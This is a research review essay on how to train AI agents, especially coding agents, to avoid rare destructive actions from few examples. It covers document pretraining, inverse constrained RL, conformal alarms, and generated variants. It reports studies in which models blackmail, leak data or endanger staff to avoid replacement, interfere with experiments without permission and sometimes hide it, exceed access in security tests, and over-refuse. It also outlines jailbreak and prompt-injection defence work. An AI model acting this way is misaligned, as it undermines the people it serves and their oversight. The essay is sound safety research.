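The agent learns to be careful from the demonstrations and learns what to be careful about from the documents. The cheese experiment shows that, in real training too, the documents a model is trained on first can determine how it interprets the demonstrations.

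### Trading examples for explanations

Li and colleagues then tested the method on scenarios like Anthropic's. In these scenarios, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were conversations with a single question and answer, without tools.

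Training on the documents before fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, even on conversations that included the assistant's step-by-step reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

The researchers also varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, making this one of the few direct measurements of how explanations and examples trade off. When the conversations didn't include step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer examples if it had first been trained on the documents, and Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer. At the Qwen2.5 ratio, 2,000 conversations would have the same effect as 80,000 without the documents.

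The documents helped less when the conversations included reasoning. Qwen3 then needed only about 10 times fewer examples with the documents than without them, and with enough examples it reached nearly zero misalignment without the documents. So a large number of examples can make up for missing background, at least when the examples state their reasons. The documents were also a lot of data, at 41 million tokens, but developers can generate documents much more easily than they can get examples from actual disasters.

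Kutasov and colleagues had similar results with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefits would last if the model were rewarded for finishing tasks quickly.

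### Explained rules and longer rules

A developer can make a rule clearer by explaining the reasons for it or by spelling it out in more detail. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules to match the length of the second. All three had the same amount of training data.

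The two longer specs, one with subrules and one with explanations, both reduced misalignment compared with the plain rules. Explanations worked better than subrules against one error, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 made this error 20% of the time with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

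Coding agents could make the same error. An agent told never to delete user data might decide that a folder of old drafts doesn't count. It would find that harder to justify if it also knew that the rule exists because lost work can't be recovered. Still, detailed rules provided some of the same benefit in the experiment, so the results support explaining rules but don't show that explanations are essential.

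### Better reasons or better answers

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their experiments don't cleanly separate the two. Before the final rewrite, the advice dataset already contained thoughtful answers from a model instructed to follow the constitution, and these presumably gave reasons. Yet training on that version reduced misalignment only from 22% to 19%, so including reasons was not enough. The rewrite may have improved the reasons, the recommended actions, the tone, or all of these.

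The test-like transcripts have the same problem. In the published example with the added instruction, the assistant discusses its obligations and plans to document the situation, object openly and use proper channels. In the example without the instruction, it rejects sabotage just as firmly, but the quoted response mentions none of these steps. The first example may therefore demonstrate a better action as well as better reasoning. A cleaner test would delete the explanations from the best responses, leave everything else unchanged and train on each version.

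There is some evidence that bad reasoning carries over from training examples. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained student models on the reasoning and answers of a teacher model that favoured gambles and sometimes made excuses for breaking rules. The students learned to make excuses too, even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so no rules were broken. If this holds more widely, developers who add reasons to a few demonstrations need to check them carefully, because bad reasons could spread as readily as good ones.

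### How small the datasets are

Three million tokens is a small dataset for a language model, but it holds far more than five examples. The 10,000 test-like transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens each. At that length, the advice dataset would hold about 1,000 conversations, or more if they were shorter, as the published example is. That count is similar to the several hundred safety examples that Bianchi, Pham and their colleagues needed to teach chat models to refuse.

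None of these experiments tested just a handful of examples with reasons attached. Li and colleagues never fine-tuned on fewer than 1,250 examples. The experiments show that reasons can reduce the number of examples needed, perhaps by a large factor, but applying the same factor to five deletions would be a guess. On the other hand, the advice dataset contained no blackmail by the assistant. If explanations can replace direct examples of a failure altogether, the scarcity of real disasters matters less.

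### Whether the improvement lasts outside the tests

Anthropic's later experience is mixed. The company reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, and it has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in all its production models since Opus 4.5. But Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

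New scenarios have also exposed new failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment the agent had objected to. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 5. Both Claude models always told the team, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

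Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would cause failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But they suggest that teaching reasons may have a weakness, because an agent that weighs the ethics of a situation may decide that its own judgment justifies overriding the user. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so Anthropic's training isn't clearly the cause.

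A model can also use reasoning to justify putting its task ahead of safety. After Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The company also blamed its own operational security.

Some targeted training does generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training against ten known problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in longer simulated conversations. Each agent had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have discouraged solutions that fit only one. So the poor result from Anthropic's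 test-like training may be due partly to its narrow scenarios, as well as to the lack of good reasons.

### Dilemmas and accidents

The blackmail test measures whether a model refrains from something it recognizes as wrong. In the typical run described above, the agent knew it was considering blackmail. Better ethical reasoning is a natural remedy for this kind of failure, and it might also help keep an agent from deleting a folder it knows belongs to someone else in order to finish a job.

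Many of the worst coding accidents involve no such temptation. The Codex runs that deleted a home directory were, by Sottiaux's account, honest mistakes. An agent that understands why people value their files can still put the wrong path in a command. Practical reasons are more useful for preventing that kind of failure, such as why an agent should print the full path and check what is there before it deletes anything. None of these experiments tested whether a model that learns such practical reasons applies them to commands it has never been shown.

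## The case for inferring the rule behind the examples

A developer can explain a rule only if someone has already worked out what it is. Alternatively, an algorithm can infer the rule from demonstrations, and the developer can then make the agent follow it on new tasks. The inferred rule is a constraint, which forbids certain situations or actions and is separate from the reward for doing the task. An agent could follow the constraint "never destroy the only copy of someone's data" while freeing disk space, migrating a database or tidying a Git repository, although these tasks have little else in common.

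Most research on inferring the rule behind examples comes from robotics, where the forbidden things are obstacles, zones and steep tilts. Any conclusion about coding agents is therefore an inference from robotics.

### What a detour reveals

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two bridges. A simulator rewards an agent for reaching a goal quickly, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. An agent that watches the expert give up reward can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it never learns about the lion.

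Their method turns this idea into a loop:

1. Start with a known reward for the task, some recorded runs by an expert, and a small neural network that scores each combination of situation and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed).
2. Train an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping to what the network allows.
3. Compare the agent's runs with the expert's. Lower the network's scores where the agent goes and the expert doesn't, and raise them where the expert goes.
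4. Repeat until the agent behaves like the expert.

In the third step, the network's weights move in the direction

(average slope of log ζ over the expert's runs) − (average slope of log ζ over the agent's runs)

where ζ is the network's score for a whole run. Once the agent and the expert visit the same places equally often, the two averages cancel and the learning stops.

A grid of nine cells shows how much a detour can reveal. The agent starts at the left of the middle row and has to reach the right of the same row, and each move costs one point. The direct route through the centre takes two moves. The expert goes along the top row instead, which takes four. If the expert always takes a shortest permitted route, we can fill in most of the grid:

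| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Middle row | Start | Forbidden | Goal |
| Bottom row | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Only a forbidden centre explains the two extra moves. But the route along the bottom also takes four moves, so the expert may have avoided something there or may simply have picked the top. Each of the three unknown cells could be allowed or forbidden, so 2³ = 8 constraints fit the demonstration.

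Real experts aren't perfect, so these methods work with probabilities. A route that breaks the constraint has probability zero, and any other route has probability

exp(β × reward of the route) / (the sum of exp(β × reward) over all permitted routes)

where β measures how reliably the expert maximizes reward. With β = 1, and leaving out routes that visit a cell twice, four of the possible constraints give these results:

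| Forbidden cells | Probability of one run along the top | Probability of five such runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 0.0002% |
| Bottom middle | 10% | 0.0008% |
| Centre | 50% | 3% |
| Centre and bottom middle | 100% | 100% |

The last constraint fits best, although the expert never gave any sign that the bottom row is dangerous. Forbidding a route that the expert didn't take always raises the probability of the routes the expert did take. Repetition makes this worse. After five runs along the top, the broader constraint is 32 times as likely as the narrower one, even if the expert goes that way out of habit. To counteract this, Anwar and colleagues add a term that pushes the network's scores towards "allowed", so that it learns few prohibitions.

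A demonstration of a different task identifies the constraint much faster. Suppose the expert must get from the bottom left to the bottom right and walks straight along the bottom row. All three unknown cells must then be allowed, which leaves only one of the eight possible constraints.

### The same inference with deletions

Now suppose a user asks an agent to free 20 GB of disk space. The quickest way is to delete a 30 GB folder of photographs that has no backup. An expert instead uses `rm -rf` on six build folders, which takes longer. This choice eliminates three of the four rules that fit the five penalized deletions. The expert uses the command, deletes files and changes folders that the user hadn't mentioned, so the only rule left is the one about irreversible loss of other people's data.

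The penalties couldn't distinguish between these rules because they showed only what to avoid, while a demonstration also shows what is allowed. A demonstration still leaves other possible rules, such as "never delete photographs" or "stay out of the user's home directory", and a developer would need further tasks to eliminate those.

The method's weak point is that it assumes we know what the expert is trying to maximize. In the grid, the score is the number of moves, but coding tasks rarely have such a simple score. The expert may have skipped the photographs because they were in an unopened folder, or because a script for clearing build folders was already available. The algorithm would infer a prohibition in either case.

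A second complication is that in Anwar and colleagues' method, the constraint depends only on the current situation and action. But whether a deletion destroys the last copy may depend on what happened to the backup an hour earlier, so the description of the situation has to include that history.

### Moving a constraint to another robot

If an algorithm has recovered the rule, that rule should also work for another agent with another task. Anwar and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot called Ant, which earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Walking backwards was easier than walking forwards, so they forbade the area more than three units behind the start. The expert was given this limit, but the learning algorithm wasn't.

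They then gave the learned constraint to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simpler robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Both reached the level of an expert that knew the limit.

A rival method, which the researchers adapted from imitation learning, had done equally well on the original robot, but its constraint failed completely on the new ones. The new robots broke no rules but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because the constraint forbade far too much. So success on the original robot didn't show which method had found a usable rule.

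The test was fairly easy in one respect, since the forbidden area stayed in the same place. For the transfer to the circling robot, Anwar and colleagues also retrained the network on position alone, because the robots had few other measurements in common. Using only position removed much of what could have gone wrong in the transfer. A developer could similarly describe each of a coding agent's actions in terms of ownership and backups, but would need to know in advance which properties matter.

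Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, dropped the assumption that the task's reward is known. They split the expert's overall reward into two parts:

total reward = task reward + constraint reward

The algorithm attributes as much of the expert's behaviour as possible to the task and treats the rest as the constraint. When a robot carries an object on a tray, for example, reaching the goal explains why the tray moves, but not why the expert keeps the object within 15° of upright.

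Jang and colleagues learned this constraint from 32 simulated demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 new set-ups with three types of object, where the success rate reached 89.1%. Anwar and colleagues' method did well when the test resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate dropped sharply with new objects. Its constraint seems to have included details of the original task that conflicted with the new one. In a separate test on 100 simple reaching tasks, Jang and colleagues' constraint was almost uncorrelated with the true task reward, while the other methods' constraints were strongly correlated with it.

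This is better evidence of a general rule, because a new object moves differently on the tray. But the hazard is still the same, and Jang and colleagues chose by hand which features the task reward could use. The robot also had to retrain with the learned constraint in each new setting. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug can't wait for it to retrain, so the agent would have to check its actions against the constraint or have learned it across many tasks beforehand.

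### When different explanations fit equally well

It is sometimes impossible to distinguish what an expert wants from what the expert is forbidden to do, however many demonstrations there are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward has to be inferred.

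In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two actions, and a rule lets it take the second at most 75% of the time. Their model assumes that better actions are more probable but not certain. If the second action is worth 2 points more than the first, an unrestricted agent would take it 88% of the time, so the rule holds the agent at exactly 75%. An agent for which the second action is worth 5 points more also stays at 75%. The two agents behave identically until somebody lifts the limit. Then the first agent takes the second action 88% of the time, and the other agent takes it 99% of the time.

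A learned reward provably carries over to every level of the limits, and to small changes in how the world responds to actions, only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. Demonstrations alone don't guarantee this. One remedy is to narrow the set of possible rewards beforehand. In a grid with 36 cells, letting the reward vary only in the 20 cells along the edge produced a learned reward that reproduced the expert's behaviour almost exactly after the limits were removed. On a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 2 (no overlap), the error was about 0.0000001. It was 0.02 when the reward could vary in every cell, and 0.24 to 0.28 when the algorithm ignored the limits.

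The theorem is about rewards, so it doesn't directly establish when a constraint can be recovered. But the same ambiguity affects any method that starts from an assumed reward. If the developer assumes the wrong reward, the inferred constraint has to account for the difference and will therefore contain part of the task.

### The point of no return

Even a perfect algorithm may infer a different rule from the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who steers through a forest without hitting a tree. The driver's rule forbids only hitting a tree. The learned constraint also forbids every combination of position and speed from which a crash is unavoidable. A safe driver never enters those states either, so safe demonstrations are consistent with both rules.

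The size of the area depends on the vehicle. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but only 5 metres if it brakes twice as hard. A constraint learned from the first car forces the second to start braking 5 metres too early.

Qadri and colleagues tested this with two versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. They trained on about 200 demonstrations per version, each with its own start and goal. The learned constraints resembled the true regions of unavoidable collision, which were larger for the less agile car. The learned constraints had errors where the demonstrations left gaps.

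A constraint learned from a clumsy system therefore makes an agile one overcautious. Learning the constraint from an agile system is less of a problem. If the demonstrator can swerve at the last moment, the learned constraint closely matches the obstacle itself, and a clumsier robot that trains with it will learn to keep a suitable distance.

The equivalent of agility for a coding agent is the ability to undo things. An administrator who can't restore a database will avoid operations that an agent with a recent snapshot could try safely, so a constraint learned from the administrator would hold the agent back. A constraint learned from someone with excellent backups could be dangerous, because an agent that only checks its next command against it, without planning ahead on its own machine, might get a warning too late to save the data.

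The enlarged constraint can also be useful because it marks the last moment at which a mistake is recoverable. An agent needs to know this before it switches off backups. Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the obstacle itself by learning a separate constraint from each of several systems that respond differently to the same controls, then keeping only what all the constraints forbid, but they leave this for future work.

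### Several tasks and well-chosen tasks

In the nine-cell grid, a second task cleared three cells at once. Kim and colleagues (2023) build on this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. Qadri and colleagues describe the method as a game between two players. The first trains a policy for each task that earns as much reward as the current constraint permits. The second looks for a single constraint that penalizes those policies as much as possible relative to the experts, averaged over all the tasks. Wrongly forbidding a place that an expert uses in another task penalizes that expert, which reduces the average difference.

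For data loss, the demonstrations would have to cover different kinds of task. One demonstration each of freeing disk space, working with a database and working with Git branches would do more to show that the common element is irreversible loss than twenty demonstrations of freeing disk space on different machines.

Developers can also choose the tasks deliberately. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), an algorithm estimates where the boundary of the forbidden region lies and how uncertain each part of it is. It finds the most uncertain point and picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe route should touch the boundary there. It then adds the demonstration to its data and repeats the process.

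With a simulated quadcopter, this method correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. Its error rate was about one-seventh as high. The advantage was much smaller for a simple rectangular obstacle, where accuracy was 97.6% compared with 96.9%. Qiu and colleagues assume that the demonstrator minimizes the distance travelled, so any bend in the route is evidence of an obstacle.

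The useful demonstrations are those where the expert could take a harmful shortcut and doesn't. A route that passes nowhere near an obstacle doesn't show where the obstacle's edge is. Similarly, a recording of an agent clearing build folders on a machine with nothing else to delete doesn't show whether it would be acceptable to delete photographs.

### How many demonstrations these methods use

The experiments described above used between one and about 200 demonstrations:

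| Constraint learned | Demonstrations | Steps in each |
|---|---|---|
| Going round a track properly | 1 | 200 |
| Keeping a simulated running robot out of a zone | 10 | 1,000 |
| Keeping the simulated Ant out of a zone | 45 | 500 |
| Carrying an object upright, in simulation | 32 | 100 |
| Carrying an object upright, with a real robot arm | 16 | 30 |
| Avoiding a round obstacle with a simulated car | about 200 | – |

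In the first experiment, by Anwar and colleagues, the agent earned reward for driving onto certain squares of a track. Without a constraint, it found it could step back and forth on one square forever. One recorded run by an expert was enough to stop this.

These numbers are less encouraging than they seem for someone with five examples, because a single demonstration contains a lot of information. The 45 runs of the Ant contain 22,500 recorded steps. The algorithms also had a simulator where they could try forbidden behaviour freely, and most of the hazards were simple shapes or angles.

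Guarantees require far more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the constraints are known, this many demonstrations are enough for the learned behaviour to come within ε of the expert's score:

N = (32R² / ε²) × ln(2d / δ)

Here d is the number of features that make up the reward, R is the largest value a feature can take, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 20 features, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21,400 demonstrations, though fewer may well be enough in practice. Doubling the number of features adds only about 10% to the total, while halving the permitted error quadruples it.

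### A guarantee from a few labels

A different approach gives up on finding the rule and draws a boundary around known dangers. In Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a person watches a robot and stops any run that becomes unsafe. Each stopped run supplies one dangerous state. The method then works as follows:

1. For each of the N dangerous states, measure the distance to the nearest of the others.
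2. Sort these N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε, and take the distance in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the radius.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the robot comes within that radius of any recorded dangerous state.

On average, the system will then miss at most a share ε of future unsafe runs. This is because, if the next dangerous state comes from the same source as the recorded ones, by symmetry it is no more likely than any of them to lie far from the rest.

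The position in the third step can't be greater than N, so the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1). With five examples, that is 1/6, or about 17%. A developer needs 99 examples to guarantee a miss rate of 1%, and 999 to guarantee 0.1%. These guarantees are averages over the many sets of examples the developer might have collected, so a particular set of five could have a higher miss rate.

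The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. A system that sounded an alarm constantly would meet it, and with only a few scattered examples the radius may have to be very large. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by also considering the distance to known safe states, which leaves the guarantee intact.

For unseen disasters, the most important condition is that future failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Feldman and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using a simulated quadcopter that could hit pillars in either half of a room. They set the miss rate to 5% and recorded 25 failures. When a quarter of the runs used to collect the data started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the test runs started there. When all the data collection runs started in the lower half, misses increased steadily as collisions in the upper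 half became more common. A held-out hazard family is missing from the recorded data, as the upper half was in the second case, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Whether an alarm built from deletions would also go off for dropping a table depends on whether the system compares the wording of commands or what would be lost. Similarly, Feldman and colleagues note that a system that looks only at a robot's position isn't affected by a change in its speed. They also warn that a poor choice of what the system looks at can leave it unable to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

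Acting on the alarms can break the assumption too. The original quadcopter crashed in 52% of runs. When Feldman and colleagues made it avoid the suspected danger region, it still crashed in 32%, because it took new routes and hit the corners of obstacles that the region didn't cover. It crashed in 14% when it followed its normal plan until the system predicted danger, then steered towards a route that had been safe before. A coding agent that only avoids actions similar to five recorded deletions could likewise find another route to the same loss. Following a known safe procedure, such as making a copy first, is closer to the quadcopter's return to a safe route.

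### Rules written in words

Unlike a constraint on a robot's position, a rule in ordinary language can guide a coding agent's use of Git, provided that the agent understands the words. Language models can also propose such rules, since their training data includes many accounts of what goes wrong with computers.

In an April 2026 study, language models inferred safety rules over three rounds of three episodes, using one-bit signals that indicated danger without explaining it. Another system, AutoSpec, learns rules from labelled traces (recordings of earlier runs).

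An agent can learn a lot from a one-bit signal if it gets the signal in the right situation. Each signal can at best halve the number of candidate rules, so the agent needs at least two signals to separate the four rules about deletion, and two are enough. Suppose that, in a test environment, the agent drops a database table that has no backup, and the alarm sounds. This eliminates the rules about `rm -rf` and about deleting files, since neither covers dropping a table. The agent then creates a temporary file that nobody asked for, and the alarm does not sound. This eliminates the rule against unrequested changes, leaving one.

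The calculation assumes that the right rule is already among the candidates and that the agent knows which action set off the alarm. That action is harder to identify if the alarm comes after a run of fifty commands. To get the first of the two signals, the agent also has to destroy a table. That is acceptable in a test environment, but someone must have thought to include a table there.

A rule may also be written in terms that fit only the environment that produced it. "Don't step on the red squares" could prevent every accident in one game and be useless in the next. To find out whether a model has inferred something more general, a developer has to test the written rule in an environment where the same kind of harm looks different. Dai and Wang's rules, drawn from recorded failures, helped on new tasks but also caused some over-refusal. The new tasks were still coding tasks, and the rules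 covered many kinds of failure besides severe actions.

One practical advantage of written rules over a network's scores is that people can read them. If a model infers the rule "never use `rm -rf`" from the five deletions, a developer can see that it is too narrow and replace it with one about irreversible loss before any agent relies on it.

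## Whether variants and paraphrases can stand in for more examples

A developer with only five deletions to train on can ask a language model to write a thousand more. That is quick and harms nobody, so if it works, the scarcity of real disasters matters much less. If agents learn only surface features, though, the copies may just teach the same surface more thoroughly. Much depends on what the new examples change:

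- A paraphrase changes only the wording. The user writes "my disk is nearly full" instead of "free up some space", and the agent destroys the same photographs with the same command.
- A functional variant changes only the means, such as destroying the photographs with `find -delete`.
- A change of setting moves the mistake somewhere else, such as from a laptop to a database server.
- A near-miss looks dangerous but is safe. The agent needs space and runs `rm -rf` on a build folder.

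### Which rules each example eliminates

Suppose the developer penalizes the first three examples and rewards the near-miss. Each penalty eliminates any rule that would have allowed the penalized action, and the reward eliminates any rule that would have forbidden the near-miss. Nobody asked for any of the four actions, including clearing the build folder.

| New example | Avoid this command | Avoid deleting files | Avoid irreversible loss of other people's data | Avoid any change not explicitly asked for |
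|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Still fits | Still fits | Still fits | Still fits |
| Photographs deleted with `find -delete` | Eliminated | Still fits | Still fits | Still fits |
| Database table dropped without a backup | Eliminated | Eliminated | Still fits | Still fits |
| Build folder cleared with `rm -rf` (rewarded) | Eliminated | Eliminated | Still fits | Eliminated |

The paraphrase doesn't eliminate any of the four rules, because all of them already forbid the action. Even a thousand paraphrases wouldn't, because they can only eliminate rules about wording, such as "hold back when the user writes 'free up some space'".

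Some changes of setting help more than others. Moving the deletion to another laptop would eliminate none of the four rules. The database example eliminates two, but it also adds a new hazard family to training, so the developer can no longer use dropped tables to test how the agent handles unseen hazards.

Adding more penalties for unrequested actions cannot eliminate the rule against unrequested changes, because that rule already forbids all of those actions. Eliminating it requires an example of a safe, unrequested action that goes unpenalized, or a penalty for a severe action that was requested.

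A network can also fit the functional variant by merely learning a list of commands to avoid. The rule "avoid `rm -rf` and `find -delete`" fits all the penalties so far, and penalizing another command would only make the list longer. The near-miss contradicts this rule because in it, one of the listed commands does no harm.

Paraphrases still help a model that depends on particular wording. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested a robot controller trained on only one wording of each instruction. Rewording the instructions cut its success rate by 38 percentage points. After training with paraphrases, rewording changed the rate by only +2 points, while a control given the same amount of extra training on the original wording still lost 32 points. However, the test paraphrases had also appeared in training. A coding agent also needs to handle instructions phrased in different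 ways, but that ability has no bearing on whether it will drop a table.

### One attack and a thousand variants

The best-known success with generated variants is in defending chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave the defender one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy, a language model made 1,000 attempts to write similar prompts about other harmful requests.

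Peng and colleagues compared five defences built from this data. The best was a separate classifier trained to check each prompt before it reached the chat model. It cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used strategies from the training data, and by 93.6% when they used altered versions that were not in it. It hardly increased refusals of ordinary queries. A defence that searched prompts for patterns of text also did well against the original strategies, but its effectiveness fell much more against the altered ones.

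Peng and colleagues also separated the effect of variety from that of training set size. When they generated fewer variants, they repeated the data to keep the training set the same size. The average success rate across original and altered attacks was 12% when they trained on only the observed attacks, repeated many times, and about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants.

These variants kept the jailbreaking strategy, which the classifier had to learn, and changed the harmful request, which it had to ignore. To do the same with the deletions, a developer would keep the permanent loss and change the command, the files and the user's request. But the developer would need to know that permanent loss is what matters before generating the variants, and the five deletions don't establish that.

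I would be cautious about extending the result to agents. The altered attacks still belonged to the six original strategies. For a coding agent, they are more like deleting files with a new command than force-pushing over a colleague's branch. The protection also came entirely from the filter, and the chat models didn't change. A coding agent behind such a filter would have the same policy as before, and any destructive command the filter missed would run. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single failure can cause substantial harm.

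### Variety against number at a fixed budget

When a model learns to use tools, the variety of examples can matter more than their number. In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks generated from real tools. Its performance on unfamiliar benchmarks improved more with 12,000 examples using tools from several fields than with 48,000 examples of web research. Adding more web research examples widened the gap on most of the benchmarks.

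Chen and colleagues also compared two ways of adding variety. One created new combinations of the same financial tools, and the other added tools from medicine, biology and academic research. Both helped, but the new combinations soon stopped adding much. Similarly, a first example of dropping a table might help a developer's agent more than a twentieth way of deleting a file. That is a guess, because they measured only skill, and safe behaviour may not spread in the same way.

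The benefit looks smaller in the safety training of chat models. When Pham and colleagues spread 150 safety examples evenly over categories of harm instead of picking them at random, the harm score fell only from 1.48 to 1.32. But a random sample already covers many categories, so variety could help more when the original examples are five nearly identical deletions.

Examples close to the boundary between safe and unsafe may help more than examples that are merely varied. *PolicyAlign* (2026) selected the instructions for which a written safety policy most changed a chat model's answer, and these worked better than the same number of random instructions. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) edited 1,121 traffic scenarios to make them dangerous. A driving system trained on the edited scenarios failed 6.5 percentage points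 less often in critical situations than one trained on the unedited versions. The overall failure rate fell only modestly, from 36.8% to 34.0%.

Variety is less dependable when the test involves a new kind of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) added more kinds of unsafe behaviour to the training data of guard models. This consistently helped them detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but for some other unseen failures it had little effect or made detection worse. Repeating examples can also work well. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a guard model trained 50 times on the same 500 examples came within 3% of one trained on the full dataset. But those examples included written reasoning, and 500 random examples are already fairly varied.

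### Practice environments written by a model

An agent can't practise on a text description alone. It needs files, tools and consequences, and language models can now write those as well.

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, built environments to train agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a database record. They did it in four steps:

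1. A language model read ordinary requests for tool use, inferred what system lay behind them, such as a hotel's booking system, and wrote a working version in code.
2. Two other agents tested the tools and checked that they followed the system's rules.
3. The language model wrote long tasks for each environment and found places where an attacker could plant instructions.
4. It wrote programs that check the final state of the environment to see whether the agent had done the user's task, the attacker's task or both.

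Filtering left 60 environments for training and 28 different ones for testing. Each training environment had five tasks, and combining each task with six attack strategies gave 1,800 candidate examples, of which 1,040 passed further checks. An environment cost about $0.59 to generate, a task $0.03 and an attack $0.05, so the training set cost roughly $140, not counting discarded environments.

The reward was the score for the user's task minus the score for the attacker's, so an agent couldn't earn the maximum by refusing to act. To test for generalization, Mou and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on three attack strategies and tested it on the other three:

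| Training | Success of the three test attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 65.6% |
| Environments without attacks | 28.8% | 72.0% |
| Three other attack strategies | 26.9% | 73.3% |
| All six attack strategies | 25.5% | 74.6% |

Training on three attack strategies protected the model against the other three almost as well as training on all six. But most of the improvement came from ordinary practice without attacks. Including attacks in training mattered more on AgentDojo, a separately developed benchmark, where ordinary practice lowered attack success only from 29.2% to 27.1% and the full training lowered it to 18.3%.

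Prompt injection involves an adversary, whereas most deletions are accidents. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of risk in *RUBAS*. They collected 82 environments with 805 tools, then had GPT-5.1 write 2,353 cases and a checklist for grading each one. The checklists cover the agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, its final answer and its helpfulness.

Reinforcement learning with these checklists lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its tool-use score fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. Training it to imitate another model's safe runs lowered the risk score only to 39.1% and cut the tool-use score to 57.6%. On one prompt-injection benchmark, imitation raised the attack success rate from 5.5% to 21.9%. So the training method matters, in addition to the variety of cases.

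In a case study by Loye and colleagues, a user asked an agent to "clear unnecessary files". The model trained with checklists recognised that data might be lost permanently and asked for confirmation, while most of the alternatives deleted files without asking. This single case doesn't show how often the model would ask.

The training set contained 2,000 harmful cases, 235 ambiguous ones and 118 harmless ones. The harmless cases were also built from neutral tools without any risk in mind, so many of them probably didn't closely resemble harmful ones. An agent could handle them correctly and still treat every file deletion as harmful.

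*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) addresses this partly through its grading. Its agents operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. An agent succeeds at a risky task only if it both finishes the work and passes the safety checks. The training data includes 81 recorded refusals, all for explicitly harmful requests or tasks with no safe solution.

### Near-misses and wrong labels

The most direct evidence for near-misses comes from classifiers of unsafe images. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) took unsafe images and changed only the unsafe part, for example by removing a weapon. They trained small classifiers on 2 to 32 images per class. Adding the edited images made the classifiers more accurate on new images, although some of the gain may have come from having more images.

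They edited unsafe images into safe ones because an unsafe image usually has one thing wrong with it, whereas there are many ways to make a safe image unsafe. A developer can do the same with the deletions by keeping the folder, the command and the request, and adding a verified backup. Asif and colleagues similarly keep the task, tools and difficulty of each harmless twin as close to the original as possible. They also never split a pair between the training and test data, since the model would then have trained on something very close to a test case.

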